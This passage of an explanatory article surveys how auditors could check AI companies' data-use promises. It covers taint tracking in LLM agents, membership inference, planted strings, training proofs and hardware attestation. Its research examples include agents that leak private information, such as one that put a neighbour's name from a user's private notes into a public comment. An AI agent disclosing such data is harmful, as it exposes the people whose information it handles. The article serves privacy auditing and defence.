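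Ignoring small attention weights would not be safe either. Xu and colleagues proved that a small change to one input can affect a transformer's output only through the attention to that input, but also that an input can determine the output even when the attention to it is weak. A model can also attend strongly to something its output doesn't use, such as the punctuation separating two parts of a prompt.

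### Labelling everything in the context

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, uses the merge rule and tries to limit its drawbacks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues designed it for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a document search or an email program (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). FIDES labels the data that tools return and checks the labels before each tool call.

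A confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read a piece of data. FIDES combines these labels the way Meta's Policy Zones combines permitted purposes, so only people allowed to read every document the model has processed may receive its answer.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant when the office closes for the holidays and tells it to email the answer to Ben. The assistant's search returns three documents.

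| Document | Permitted readers | Needed for the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Office calendar | Ana, Ben, Cem, Dana | Yes |
| Project plan | Ana, Ben, Cem | No |
| Ana's salary review | Ana, Dana | No |

Ana is the only person on all three lists, so if the model reads all three documents, the merge rule blocks the email to Ben, even though the date comes from a calendar that Ben can open. The restriction also stays with the conversation, so if Ana next asks for a summary of a public web page, the assistant can't send that to Ben either.

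Meta's engineers call this over-tainting "label creep". Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using groups of agents that shared tasks, typically of 20 tool calls each. The agents permanently kept every label they encountered. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

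Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because an agent that relayed a message picked up its label. When four of 20 calls were sensitive, sending messages through a central agent raised the affected share by about 5 percentage points over an ideal layout. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread. But labels still spread in the ideal layout, so the researchers concluded that system design alone could not solve the problem. The simulation contained no language models, so it shows how far labels spread under the merge rule but not how many are wrong.

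FIDES avoids some label creep by storing a restricted document in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The agent can then forward Ana's salary review to Dana without the model reading it, so the rest of the conversation stays unrestricted.

If the agent needs a fact from a hidden document, FIDES can query a separate, isolated model and restrict the form of its answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which a company's policy may allow. But small disclosures add up, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among a million. A mood score from 1 to 10 carries at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), but a year of daily scores could carry about 1,200 bits.

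FIDES's guarantee covers only explicit flows. Suppose an agent reads a diary and books a therapist only if the user seems depressed. The booking reveals the user's mood even if it contains nothing from the diary. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would, in effect, stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after using a tool that might read confidential data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that the guarantee assumes a deterministic model, but chatbots often give different responses to the same prompt.

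*SPA* (2026) describes a system that covers implicit flows in an agent's plan. The agent writes the plan as a series of steps, and the system checks the steps before allowing them. Any step inside a branch or loop takes on the label of the data that controls it. The therapist booking would therefore carry the diary's label, and the system could block it.

Conservative labels are most useful to an auditor when a label is missing. If the company labelled every source correctly and nobody removed a label along the way, an email without the salary review's label shows that the model had not read the review and so could not have copied anything from it. A label that is present shows only that the model had access to the review. FlowDroid, by contrast, is more useful when it reports a flow.

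The diary's developer could make the claim about location easy to check by leaving `today.place` out of line 10. The score would then carry no location label under the merge rule. A place name that the user typed into the entry would carry only the text's label.

Labels like these cover only what the model reads while it is running. If a model had learned Ana's salary during training, it could reveal the figure in an answer whose label carries no restrictions.

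### Writing the answer again from fewer documents

Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could also work with a more permissive method, which tests whether the model needed the restricted documents. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe the steps:

1. The model answers using all the documents, and the system works out the merged label.
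2. The system tries a less restrictive label by removing every document that this label would not cover. It then measures how well the model can predict the original answer from the remaining documents.
3. If the prediction is nearly as good as before, the system accepts the label and looks for one that is less restrictive still.
4. The model writes a new answer using only the remaining documents, and the system gives this answer the new label.

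The second step uses perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. Suppose this mean is 0.80 with all three of Ana's documents, for a perplexity of 1.25. With only the office calendar, the mean falls to 0.77, for a perplexity of about 1.30. If the system allows an increase of up to 0.1, it accepts the calendar's label, and the assistant can email Ben.

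If Ana had instead asked who was working on the project, the average probability with only the calendar might be 0.10. Perplexity would rise to 10, and the system would reject the label. It could then try the calendar together with the project plan, which Ben is also allowed to read.

This method is safe because the model writes a new answer without the salary review. The original answer might contain a detail from the review even if most of it can be predicted from the calendar, but the new answer can't copy from a document the model no longer has. A slight implicit flow remains, because the system chose which label to accept by comparing the documents with the original answer, which may have drawn on the review.

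Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. In each, it found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases and improved on the merged label in at least half. The search is certain to find every suitable label only if extra documents never worsen the model's predictions, which isn't always true. When extra documents do worsen them, an answer may keep a stricter label than it needs.

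In the diary app, the system would probably find that the model could predict the score without the location but not without the text. It would then regenerate the score from the text alone and drop the location label. An auditor could then tell the developer that the location had no direct part in the score the app sent. But the developer has to build this method into the app, because generating a new score does not show how the model produced one the app has already sent.

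### Measuring influence in bits

Geometric Information Flow (*GIF*; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a chosen part of a prompt affects the model's next token, instead of using a yes-or-no label.

They consider adding a small random change, *U*, to the lists of numbers that represent this part of the prompt, such as the diary text, while leaving the rest of the prompt alone. They then ask how much a person who saw only the next token would learn about *U*. If the change had no effect on the output, the person would learn nothing and the flow would be zero.

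An exact calculation would take too long for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues approximate the model near the prompt with a Gaussian channel, a standard description of a noisy communication line:

*Y* = *AU* + *N*.

Here *N* is random noise with a variance of 1, and the matrix *A* describes how strongly changes to the input move the model's output probabilities. If *U* has variance *τ* in each direction, the information that gets through, in bits, is

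½ Σ log₂(1 + *τλ*ᵢ),

where each *λ*ᵢ is an eigenvalue of *A*ᵀ*A* and measures how strongly the channel transmits changes in one direction.

The formula is easier to work through if the mood model can choose only "low" or "high". Then at most one *λ* is above zero, and it equals

*λ* = *p*(1 − *p*)*g*²,

where *p* is the probability of "low" and *g* measures how sharply a change in the input shifts the balance between the two answers. The table applies this to three cases with invented numbers.

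| Part of the prompt | *p* | *τg*² | *τλ* | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, when the model is undecided | 0.5 | 12 | 3 | 1 bit |
| Place, when the model is undecided | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.007 bits |
| Text, when the model is almost certain | 0.999 | 12 | 0.012 | 0.009 bits |

The first two results make sense. The text has a strong effect, and a choice between two answers can reveal at most one bit. The place has almost no effect.

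The third result shows a serious weakness in GIF. Suppose the user writes "This was the worst day of my life" and the model gives the answer "low" a probability of 99.9%. A small change to the numbers representing this sentence would not change the answer, so GIF gives the text a score close to zero. But the answer still depends on the text and reveals to the server that the user had a bad day.

Xu and colleagues identify this problem in several methods that measure sensitivity to small changes, including GIF. The problem is common in practice. In about one in five of its outputs, the open model Qwen3-8B gave less than 1% of the probability to all other tokens.

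Štorek and colleagues proved that GIF does not understate the flow as the random changes become very small. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. In symbols, if *I* is the true flow, then

*I* ≤ GIF + *o*(*τ*),

where *o*(*τ*) is an error that shrinks faster than *τ* as *τ* approaches zero.

The proof applies to small changes around one prompt and to one output token at a time. It also requires that, near that prompt, a linear approximation of the change in the model's internal state has an error no larger than a constant times the square of the size of the input change.

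The proof doesn't cover what would happen if the user had written a completely different entry, and it gives no fixed limit on the error for a particular value of *τ*. It also doesn't verify the software, which estimates the flow from a few random probes. The proof assumes that the published accuracy of this method is correct.

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on web tasks in which an agent might unnecessarily disclose private information. They counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were private. Averaged over six models, this count ranked a run that leaked private information above one that didn't about 75% of the time, compared with 57% for an earlier attention-based method and 50% for guessing. GIF's results for individual models ranged from 61% to 84%. The paper's stronger headline results come mainly from tests of a different security problem.

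In one run, an agent turned a user's private notes into a public comment that included a neighbour's name but not the user's home address. GIF gave the address a score of zero, while the attention method gave it 9%. Štorek and colleagues call this an ability to "certify zero flow", but Xu and colleagues proved that low sensitivity doesn't guarantee that an input has no effect on the output. Reading the comment was an easy way to confirm that the agent hadn't copied the address, but a mood score can't be checked that way.

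Xu and colleagues built their own tool, Sightline, which learns from labelled examples to tell attention that affects the output from attention that doesn't. The user sets an acceptable miss rate, such as 1% of real flows. In tests on four models, Sightline missed about 1% and removed 43.9–65.6% of the false labels that the merge rule produces. The expected miss rate applies on average to calls that resemble the examples used to set it, but might not apply to a call that a company designed to hide a flow.

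Even a 1% miss rate leaves considerable doubt about any one clean result, because most inputs do reach the output. If 870 of 1,000 inputs reached the output, Sightline would wrongly clear about 9 of them and correctly clear between 57 and 85 of the other 130. Roughly one in ten of its clean results would therefore be wrong.

An auditor could use either tool to decide where to look first. A high score for the diary text would be a good reason to examine what the app sends, but a low score from GIF would not support the claim that "nothing you write leaves your phone". Both tools need access to a model's internal calculations, but both teams found that a different open model could replace the one under study with little loss of accuracy. An auditor might therefore not need the company's model, but would still need the prompts and outputs.

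### Reconstructing flows from logs

NeuroTaint looks for flows in the record of what an agent has done. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, designed it to use logs of prompts, tool calls, memory operations and the model's intermediate reasoning, without the model's weights. When the agent sends an email or writes a report, NeuroTaint compares the content with each earlier source that could have contributed to it. It tries up to four comparisons:

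1. It looks for a marker, a unique random string that it added to the source's data when the agent received it.
2. It looks for shared wording. It finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. A result of at least 0.15 normally counts as a match.
3. It compares meanings by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. The usual threshold is 0.60.
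4. It divides the source into short passages and compares the meaning of each one, in case a single relevant paragraph is buried in a long document.

If none of these comparisons finds a match, NeuroTaint checks whether the source influenced the agent's action without being copied. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

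NeuroTaint also tracks data between sessions. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast to its memory and uses it in a report three days later. The log of the second session shows only an ordinary memory lookup. NeuroTaint can connect the report to the original document because it stores the forecast's label with the forecast and restores the label when the agent retrieves the data. Both this method and NeuroTaint's markers require it to be in place when the agent first saves the data, so an auditor who received only old logs could use neither.

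The mood score shows why several tests are necessary. Suppose the mood score is 2. If the diary text also contains a 2, perhaps in "2 pm", the shared-wording score is 1, a perfect match. If it doesn't, the shared-wording score is 0. Neither result has anything to do with the user's mood. Comparing meanings is also unreliable here because, as *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out, similarity scores work poorly on short or restructured outputs.

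If the comparisons find no match, the result depends on the removal test. Without the diary text, the app would probably not have sent a 2, so NeuroTaint should detect the flow. But the test relies on a language model to predict what would have happened, without running the app again.

Removal tests can also miss flows when information is duplicated. If the model reads both today's entry and a weekly summary that describes the same bad day, removing either one may leave the score unchanged. NeuroTaint removes sources one at a time, so it could miss both flows. Xu and colleagues found this weakness in a related method that removes one input and measures the effect on the model's output. On duplicated content, that method ranked a real flow above a false one only 54–69% of the time, compared with at least 99% for Sightline.

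To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. Half were meant to contain a flow from a source to a sink. They named the benchmark TaintBench, which is also the name of an unrelated suite of Android malware. The last row of the table leaves out four frameworks in which FIDES reported no flows.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint, 400 scenarios | 92.1% | 93.5% | 0.928 |
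| FIDES, 400 scenarios | 50.5% | 54.0% | 0.522 |
| FIDES, 320 scenarios | 50.5% | 67.5% | 0.578 |

Those four frameworks account for 40 of FIDES's 92 misses. FIDES reported nothing in any of their 80 scenarios, which suggests that it may not have been working properly with these frameworks, although the paper doesn't explain the result. Even when they are excluded, FIDES scores far below NeuroTaint.

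The comparison also favours NeuroTaint because its developers designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow it is meant to detect. FIDES is meant to block forbidden actions before they happen. It labels everything in the context, so it raised 106 false alarms on harmless scenarios, through the same over-tainting as in Ana's example.

Cai and colleagues also labelled each scenario by what they intended to happen, even if the agent did something else. When they replaced the original model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%. They attribute this partly to agents that never carried out the planned flow. The test still counted those scenarios as misses, so the measured recall is not the share of actual flows that NeuroTaint would find.

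In the main test, NeuroTaint missed 13 flows. In ten of them, the information had become hard to recognise, often after repeated rewording. A company's data could be reworded many more times than in these short scenarios, so if NeuroTaint found no flows, that would only weakly support a claim that the company never discloses certain data.

A reported flow is more useful because NeuroTaint shows its route from source to sink, which a person can check against the logs. This check works only if the logs are complete and genuine. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few reported any protection against log tampering. A company that controls its own logs could delete the record of a disclosure before an audit.

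The auditor would also have to rule out coincidence. Most of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms came from scenarios where the output shared a topic with a source or the model could have produced it from general knowledge. If an agent reads a confidential report about a company and then writes that the company is based in Paris, the fact may have come from the report or from the model's training data.

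## Checking what a model was trained on

An agent's log can't show what its model learned during training, so an auditor can't use it to check the claim "we do not train on your conversations." The auditor can instead test the finished model for traces of the conversations, or examine the developer's record of how it trained the model.

### Why training defeats a yes-or-no label

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of records, measures how badly the model predicts them, and works out how to change each weight to improve the predictions. If *g*ᵢ is the change that record *i* calls for, the new weights are, in simplified form,

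*w* + *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n*,

where *w* stands for the old weights, *n* is the number of records in the batch and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose one record in the batch is the chat about a child's coeliac disease. Under FlowDroid's rule for addition, the chat's label spreads to practically every weight and stays there, because later steps start from those weights. The same happens with every other record, so the finished model carries every label, and the merge rule passes them all to each of its replies.

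These labels are correct, since each record did influence the weights. A company's own lineage records can show whether the chat went into the training job, but to learn more than that, an auditor needs a measure of how much the chat influenced the weights.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record. Compare two training runs that differ only in whether they include a particular record. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. The training method is differentially private if, for any set *S* of possible models,

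P(*S*, with the record) ≤ exp(*ε*) × P(*S*, without the record),

and the same holds with the two runs swapped. Here exp(*ε*) is the number *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *ε*. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection, and at zero the record has no effect at all.

This also limits what anyone can learn from the model about whether the record was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, studying the model multiplies the odds that the record was used by the ratio of those two probabilities, which is at most exp(*ε*). If *ε* = 1 and someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the developer used the record, their odds are 1 to 1. Studying the model can raise them to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 2.72/3.72, or 73%. This limit applies to any test, even one with access to all the weights.

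The protection weakens quickly for someone with several records, because the factors multiply. For ten chats at *ε* = 1, the odds could shift by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start. At each step, the software capped how much any one record could change the weights, then added random noise. This gave an *ε* of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an allowance of about one in nine billion for the limit to fail. The guarantee covers each sequence rather than each person, and the same document could enter the training data up to seven times. The privacy protection also made the model worse, so that it performed about as well as ordinary models of similar size from five years earlier.

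Differential privacy supports the claim that nobody can learn much about any single record from the model, but not the claim that the record was "not used for training". A company that promised to leave a chat out breaks its promise when the chat enters the training job, however much noise the software adds. Differential privacy would also make the broken promise harder to detect. At *ε* = 1, a test that wrongly accuses 1% of developers who kept the promise could catch at most about 2.7% of those who broke it.

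### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second program to recognise how a model's predictions differ between records it was trained on and new ones. They found that classifiers built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon could be vulnerable to this attack.

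The simplest test for a language model uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the words of a text. A low loss suggests that the text was in the training data, but some texts, such as a standard apology for a late reply, are easy to predict even if the model never saw them. The Zlib test allows for this by comparing the loss with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

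Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training record above a random new one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They matched the training texts and new texts closely in wording and, where possible, in date and quality, so that a test couldn't succeed just because one group was more recent. The best tests, including Zlib, had an average AUC of only 0.68. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other kinds of text. Scores rose as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion weights, then levelled off at 32 billion. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, so a high score is weak evidence if the groups are badly matched.

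A test with an AUC of 0.68 gives only weak evidence about any one chat. If the scores of training texts and new texts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged only 1% of new texts would catch about 5% of training texts. If 20% of companies' denials are false, as in the earlier examples, finding that a chat is not flagged would lower the chance of a false denial only to about 19%.

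Better tests exist, but they need far more computing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models for comparison. For each text, they checked whether the tested model's loss was more like that of models trained with the text or models trained without it. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. For the largest model, with about 1 billion weights, it was 0.553. Repetition made detection easier. Training a small model with two passes through half the data, instead of one pass through all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

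*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the weak results to how developers train large models. They use more data and make fewer passes through it, so the model fits each record less closely. Newer tests pool evidence from many records, which could help a publisher who suspects a developer used its whole archive, but not a person with only three chats to test.

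*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes a test that questions a model about an entity, such as a person, instead of measuring its loss on a text. It reports AUCs up to 0.94, though the test worked less well on a model with 72 billion weights than on one with 7 billion. A model can also learn about a person from a news article, so a positive result would not show that the developer had trained it on the person's chats.

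### Why a high score isn't proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, object to using even a good membership test as evidence against a developer. Suppose a journalist finds that a model predicts her article unusually well. To accuse the developer, she needs the test's false-positive rate, to show that this would rarely happen if the developer had left the article out. Measuring that rate would mean retraining the model many times without the article, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and could not afford the retraining anyway.

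Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from texts that the developer could not have used. One option is articles published after the model's training cut-off, but these cover different events and might be harder to predict for that reason alone.

Unpublished drafts are another possible source of comparison text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the books, would still predict the published text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because other people wrote about Harry Potter after the book was published and the model learned from their writing.

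A private chat largely avoids that problem because other people don't write about it. But the user still has no set of equally likely chats to compare it with, unless part of the chat was random from the start.

### Planting a random string

Choosing the test string at random gives the test a known false-positive rate. A user who has opted out of training could list 1,000 random strings of the same form, pick one at random and type it into a chat. When the developer releases its next model, an auditor would rank all 1,000 strings by the model's loss on each.

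Suppose the model ranks the planted string first. If the developer did not train on the chat, the user's random draw of that string had no effect on the model, so the chance of this result is 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the auditor counts a place in the top *k* of *N* strings as a positive result, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. Zhang and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about how the developer trained the model.

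The probability that the developer is innocent depends on how common false denials are and how often the test detects real use, as well as on the 1 in 1,000 chance of a first place by luck. If 20% of denials are false and the test catches half of them, a denial is about 99% likely to be false when the test gives a first place. But if 1,000 users of honest companies each ran the test, on average one would get a first place by luck. The auditor therefore has to count all the attempts, including those that found nothing.

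The user should record the lottery's result somewhere tamper-proof before the model's release. The string must not appear anywhere else. The user should avoid the feedback buttons, because an opt-out may not cover chats sent as feedback. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the auditor should test it from a different account.

Measuring the loss requires the probabilities that the model gives to each token, which developers don't always provide. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) suggests planting made-up facts instead, such as "Heritage Pie is from Argentina". An auditor can test for these facts by asking the chatbot about them. Sentences like this are also more likely than random strings to survive the filters that developers use to clean their data.

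Some texts already contain random strings, such as the cryptographic hashes in a company's files. An auditor can generate any number of other strings in the same format for comparison. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these existing strings to audit finished models, so nobody has to plant anything before training.

A planted string is good evidence about the chat that contains it but weak evidence about other chats. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that adding more planted strings can greatly increase how much a model memorises, so an auditor who planted thousands of them might change what the test is meant to measure.

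### Recovering the text itself

Luck is not a plausible explanation for a model reproducing a passage, provided the passage is long and unpredictable and the prompt does not give it away. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts the tester tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. With 100 prompts and a billion equally likely continuations, the rate would be about 1 in 10 million.

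In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less.

Those books were more likely to be recoverable than a private chat would be, because a famous book probably appears in the training data many times, in copies and quotations, while a chat may appear once. A recovered passage also doesn't show where the developer got it. If a user had posted the chat on a public forum, the developer could have collected it there without using its own chat logs.

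### Why finding nothing proves little

A model can fail to reproduce text it was trained on, so a negative result from a memorisation test does not show that the text was absent from the training data. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples from VaultGemma's training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even allowing for small differences.

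If another model summarises a chat before training, as in the synthetic text example, a planted string will probably disappear and the loss on the original wording may be no lower than usual. A filter on the finished chatbot could block passages that the model would otherwise recite. The developer may also have used the chat for a different model from the one being tested.

Different tests can't fully make up for one another's weaknesses either. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well membership inference worked on it. An auditor therefore needs evidence about the training process itself to support a denial.

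### Checking a training transcript

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that the developer give an auditor a transcript of the model's training. The transcript contains the training data in order, the code and a series of checkpoints. The auditor then checks whether the transcript is genuine.

Repeating the whole training run would take too much computation, so the researchers rely on the fact that a model predicts a record unusually well for a short time after training on it. They measure this as the average loss on texts held back from training, minus the loss on the record. If the transcript is genuine, this difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the record's place in the training order. The auditor can check 1% of the records for such jumps and repeat only the stretches of training that look suspicious.

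A dishonest developer might train on users' chats and then invent a harmless dataset that would lead to the same weights. To prevent this, the check requires the developer to calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, which is a short digital fingerprint. Changing one character in the dataset would produce a completely different order, and the jumps would no longer match it.

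The checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, plus whatever is needed to repeat any suspicious stretches. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they could detect when a developer had skipped even a modest share of the data it declared.

Undeclared data is harder to detect because the auditor doesn't know which records to test. The auditor can still look for an unusually large change in the weights between two checkpoints. Choi and colleagues produced a visible change by adding 5% more data of a different kind to one stretch of training. That stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so the addition equaled about 25,000 chats of 1,000 tokens each. Smaller additions could go unnoticed, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

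An auditor who already had the chats of people who had opted out could learn more by testing every checkpoint for a jump in the model's performance on those chats than by running a membership test on the finished model alone.

The auditor has to see the developer's data and weights, or at least work with them on a secure computer. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, because the data doesn't exist until training is under way. This gap is serious because developers now commonly use reinforcement learning in the final stage of training.

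### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use such proofs in a system called ZkAudit:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training record. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, hiding the record but preventing the developer from changing it later.
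2. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the records.
3. The developer proves that it carried out each training step correctly, beginning with random weights or a public model, and publishes a commitment to the finished weights.
4. An auditor sends a question in the form of a program, such as one that counts how many chats on a list are in the data. The developer runs it and publishes the answer with a proof.

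Unlike any statistical test of the finished model, a proof that covers all of training rules out undeclared data in that model's training, because it shows that the final weights were computed from the committed records alone.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. An audit cost as little as $10 for a small recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier, but language models are far larger. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million weights. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps. Proving that many steps one after another at Kaizen's speed would take about 2.8 years, even for a model with a hundredth of VaultGemma's weights.

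Liang and colleagues' own system is much faster. They estimate that it takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion weights, based on adding up measurements of the main operations. The system proves how a committed model performs on texts that the auditor chooses afterwards. It does not prove what data the developer used, even though its name stands for "proof of training".

That could still be useful for the test with planted strings. A developer could prove the model's loss on all 1,000 strings without revealing its weights, and couldn't adjust the model after learning what the strings were. Separate proofs for each string would take about 14 hours in total. A poor ranking would still be weak evidence that the developer had left the chat out.

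Even a complete proof of training depends on honest records. A developer could commit to a summary of a chat instead of the chat itself, and a search for the original wording would find nothing. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) states that its own method and earlier proofs of training assume someone has authenticated the dataset. These methods do not protect against a developer who forges the data.

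### Sending questions to the data

An auditor can also search a dataset that never leaves the developer's computers. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* reports a trial with EleutherAI, a research group that held a private training set of over 200,000 documents. The auditor received imitation data with the same structure and used it to write and test a search program. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real data and sent back a summary of the results.

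The keyword search looked for documents about three biological agents. For "subtilis", a soil bacterium, precision and recall were both 79%. For "influenza", precision was 21% and recall 57%, so most of the documents it found were irrelevant and it missed many relevant ones. A search for the account IDs of people who had opted out should be much more accurate, unless the developer has removed the IDs.

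OpenMined's software, PySyft, has also run inside companies. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes how four outside researchers used it to study recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. The software applied differential privacy to the answers so they couldn't reveal information about individual users.

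An auditor who asked how many opted-out chats were in a training set could easily tell 30,000 from zero, despite the noise that differential privacy adds. But the noise would hide whether one particular person's chat was there, as it is designed to do.

This method requires little beyond staff time and ordinary computing, but it doesn't rule out undeclared training data. The developer chooses which dataset to load and could leave out the files containing the chats. OpenMined lists as future work a proof that the program ran as specified and on the promised data.

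### Hardware that signs a record

Some processors can supply that kind of proof using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or alter while a program runs. The hardware computes a hash of the software loaded there and signs it with a key built into the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can check the signature, a process called remote attestation.

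*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. The system runs a job such as fine-tuning, takes fingerprints of the data, the operation and the resulting model, and has the hardware sign them together. It adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations, and the auditor doesn't see the data or the weights.

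A large training set doesn't fit in protected memory, so the owner could alter a file on disk between one reading and the next. The system fingerprints each record as the job reads it, then combines the fingerprints with a multiset hash, which produces the same value whatever order the records arrive in. If someone replaced a record, the combined fingerprint would no longer match.

For large models, this approach is now a more practical way to tie a model to its data than transcripts or zero-knowledge proofs. It doesn't rely on statistical signs, as transcripts do, which can miss a small addition to the data, and its overhead is tiny compared with that of a zero-knowledge proof. However, the auditor has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware, even though the developer under audit may own the building that houses it. *Show Me You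 Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) therefore recommends zero-knowledge proofs for auditors who want to rely on cryptography alone, and hardware for those willing to trust its manufacturers.

A fingerprint doesn't describe what is in the data, so to check a promise to exclude opted-out users' chats, the auditor would need a second signed job that searched the same dataset for those users' IDs. If the developer began with an existing model, that model would need its own signed record, as would any earlier model it was built from, back to the first training run.

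Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can also use this technique to sign chat sessions, so a user could confirm that a reply came from the model the auditor examined.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that extend the protection to several AI chips by also encrypting the links between them. For older chips without these features, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a compromise for differentially private training. A protected processor generates the noise, updates the model and rechecks a random sample of the work it sends to the unprotected chips. This would let an auditor confirm that a developer had added the noise it claimed. According to Liang and colleagues, a cryptographic proof of the same thing took about 100 hours for a model with only 41,000 weights.

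### A model the developer didn't declare

The table compares what each method can establish about the training run that a developer declares.

| Method | Added cost | Does it exclude undeclared data from that run? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | About 1.3% of training, plus any repeated stretches | Only large additions |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Minutes per step, even for small models | Yes, if it covers every step |
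| Remote questions | Mostly staff time | No |
| Hardware attestation | Less than 11% for common operations | Yes, if the signed code reads no other data and the hardware is secure |

None of these methods rules out a second model that the developer never mentioned. A company could have a perfect proof that one model was trained only on permitted data and still secretly train another on users' chats.

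User chats can influence a model even if its training data contains none. Suppose a company trains Model A on user chats, has it write synthetic text, and trains Model B on that text. A proof of Model B's training data would correctly show that it contained no chats. To find the problem, an auditor would have to ask which model wrote the synthetic text and demand a proof for that model as well.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats ruling out undeclared work as a separate task from checking declared work. An inspector would have to account for everything the known data centres did, and then establish that there were no hidden ones. The paper suggests comparing a data centre's power use with its declared jobs, or attaching devices that record the traffic between chips. Both methods need substantial research before they could withstand a determined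 cheat.

They also wrote for governments that want to monitor thousands of chips running for months. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand chats takes far less computing and could go unnoticed among a company's ordinary jobs. Of the measures they consider, those that rely on people, such as staff interviews and protected ways for employees to report violations, need the least preparation.

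## How broken data-use promises have come to light

Some broken promises become public because an outsider examines an app, and others only because someone obtains a company's emails or questions its staff. The FTC has settled cases of both kinds, including ones involving the period-tracking app Flo, the photo storage app Ever, and the dating service OkCupid. None of the three companies admitted the FTC's main allegations, though a jury later heard some of the evidence in Flo's case.

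### Flo: health facts in the names of events

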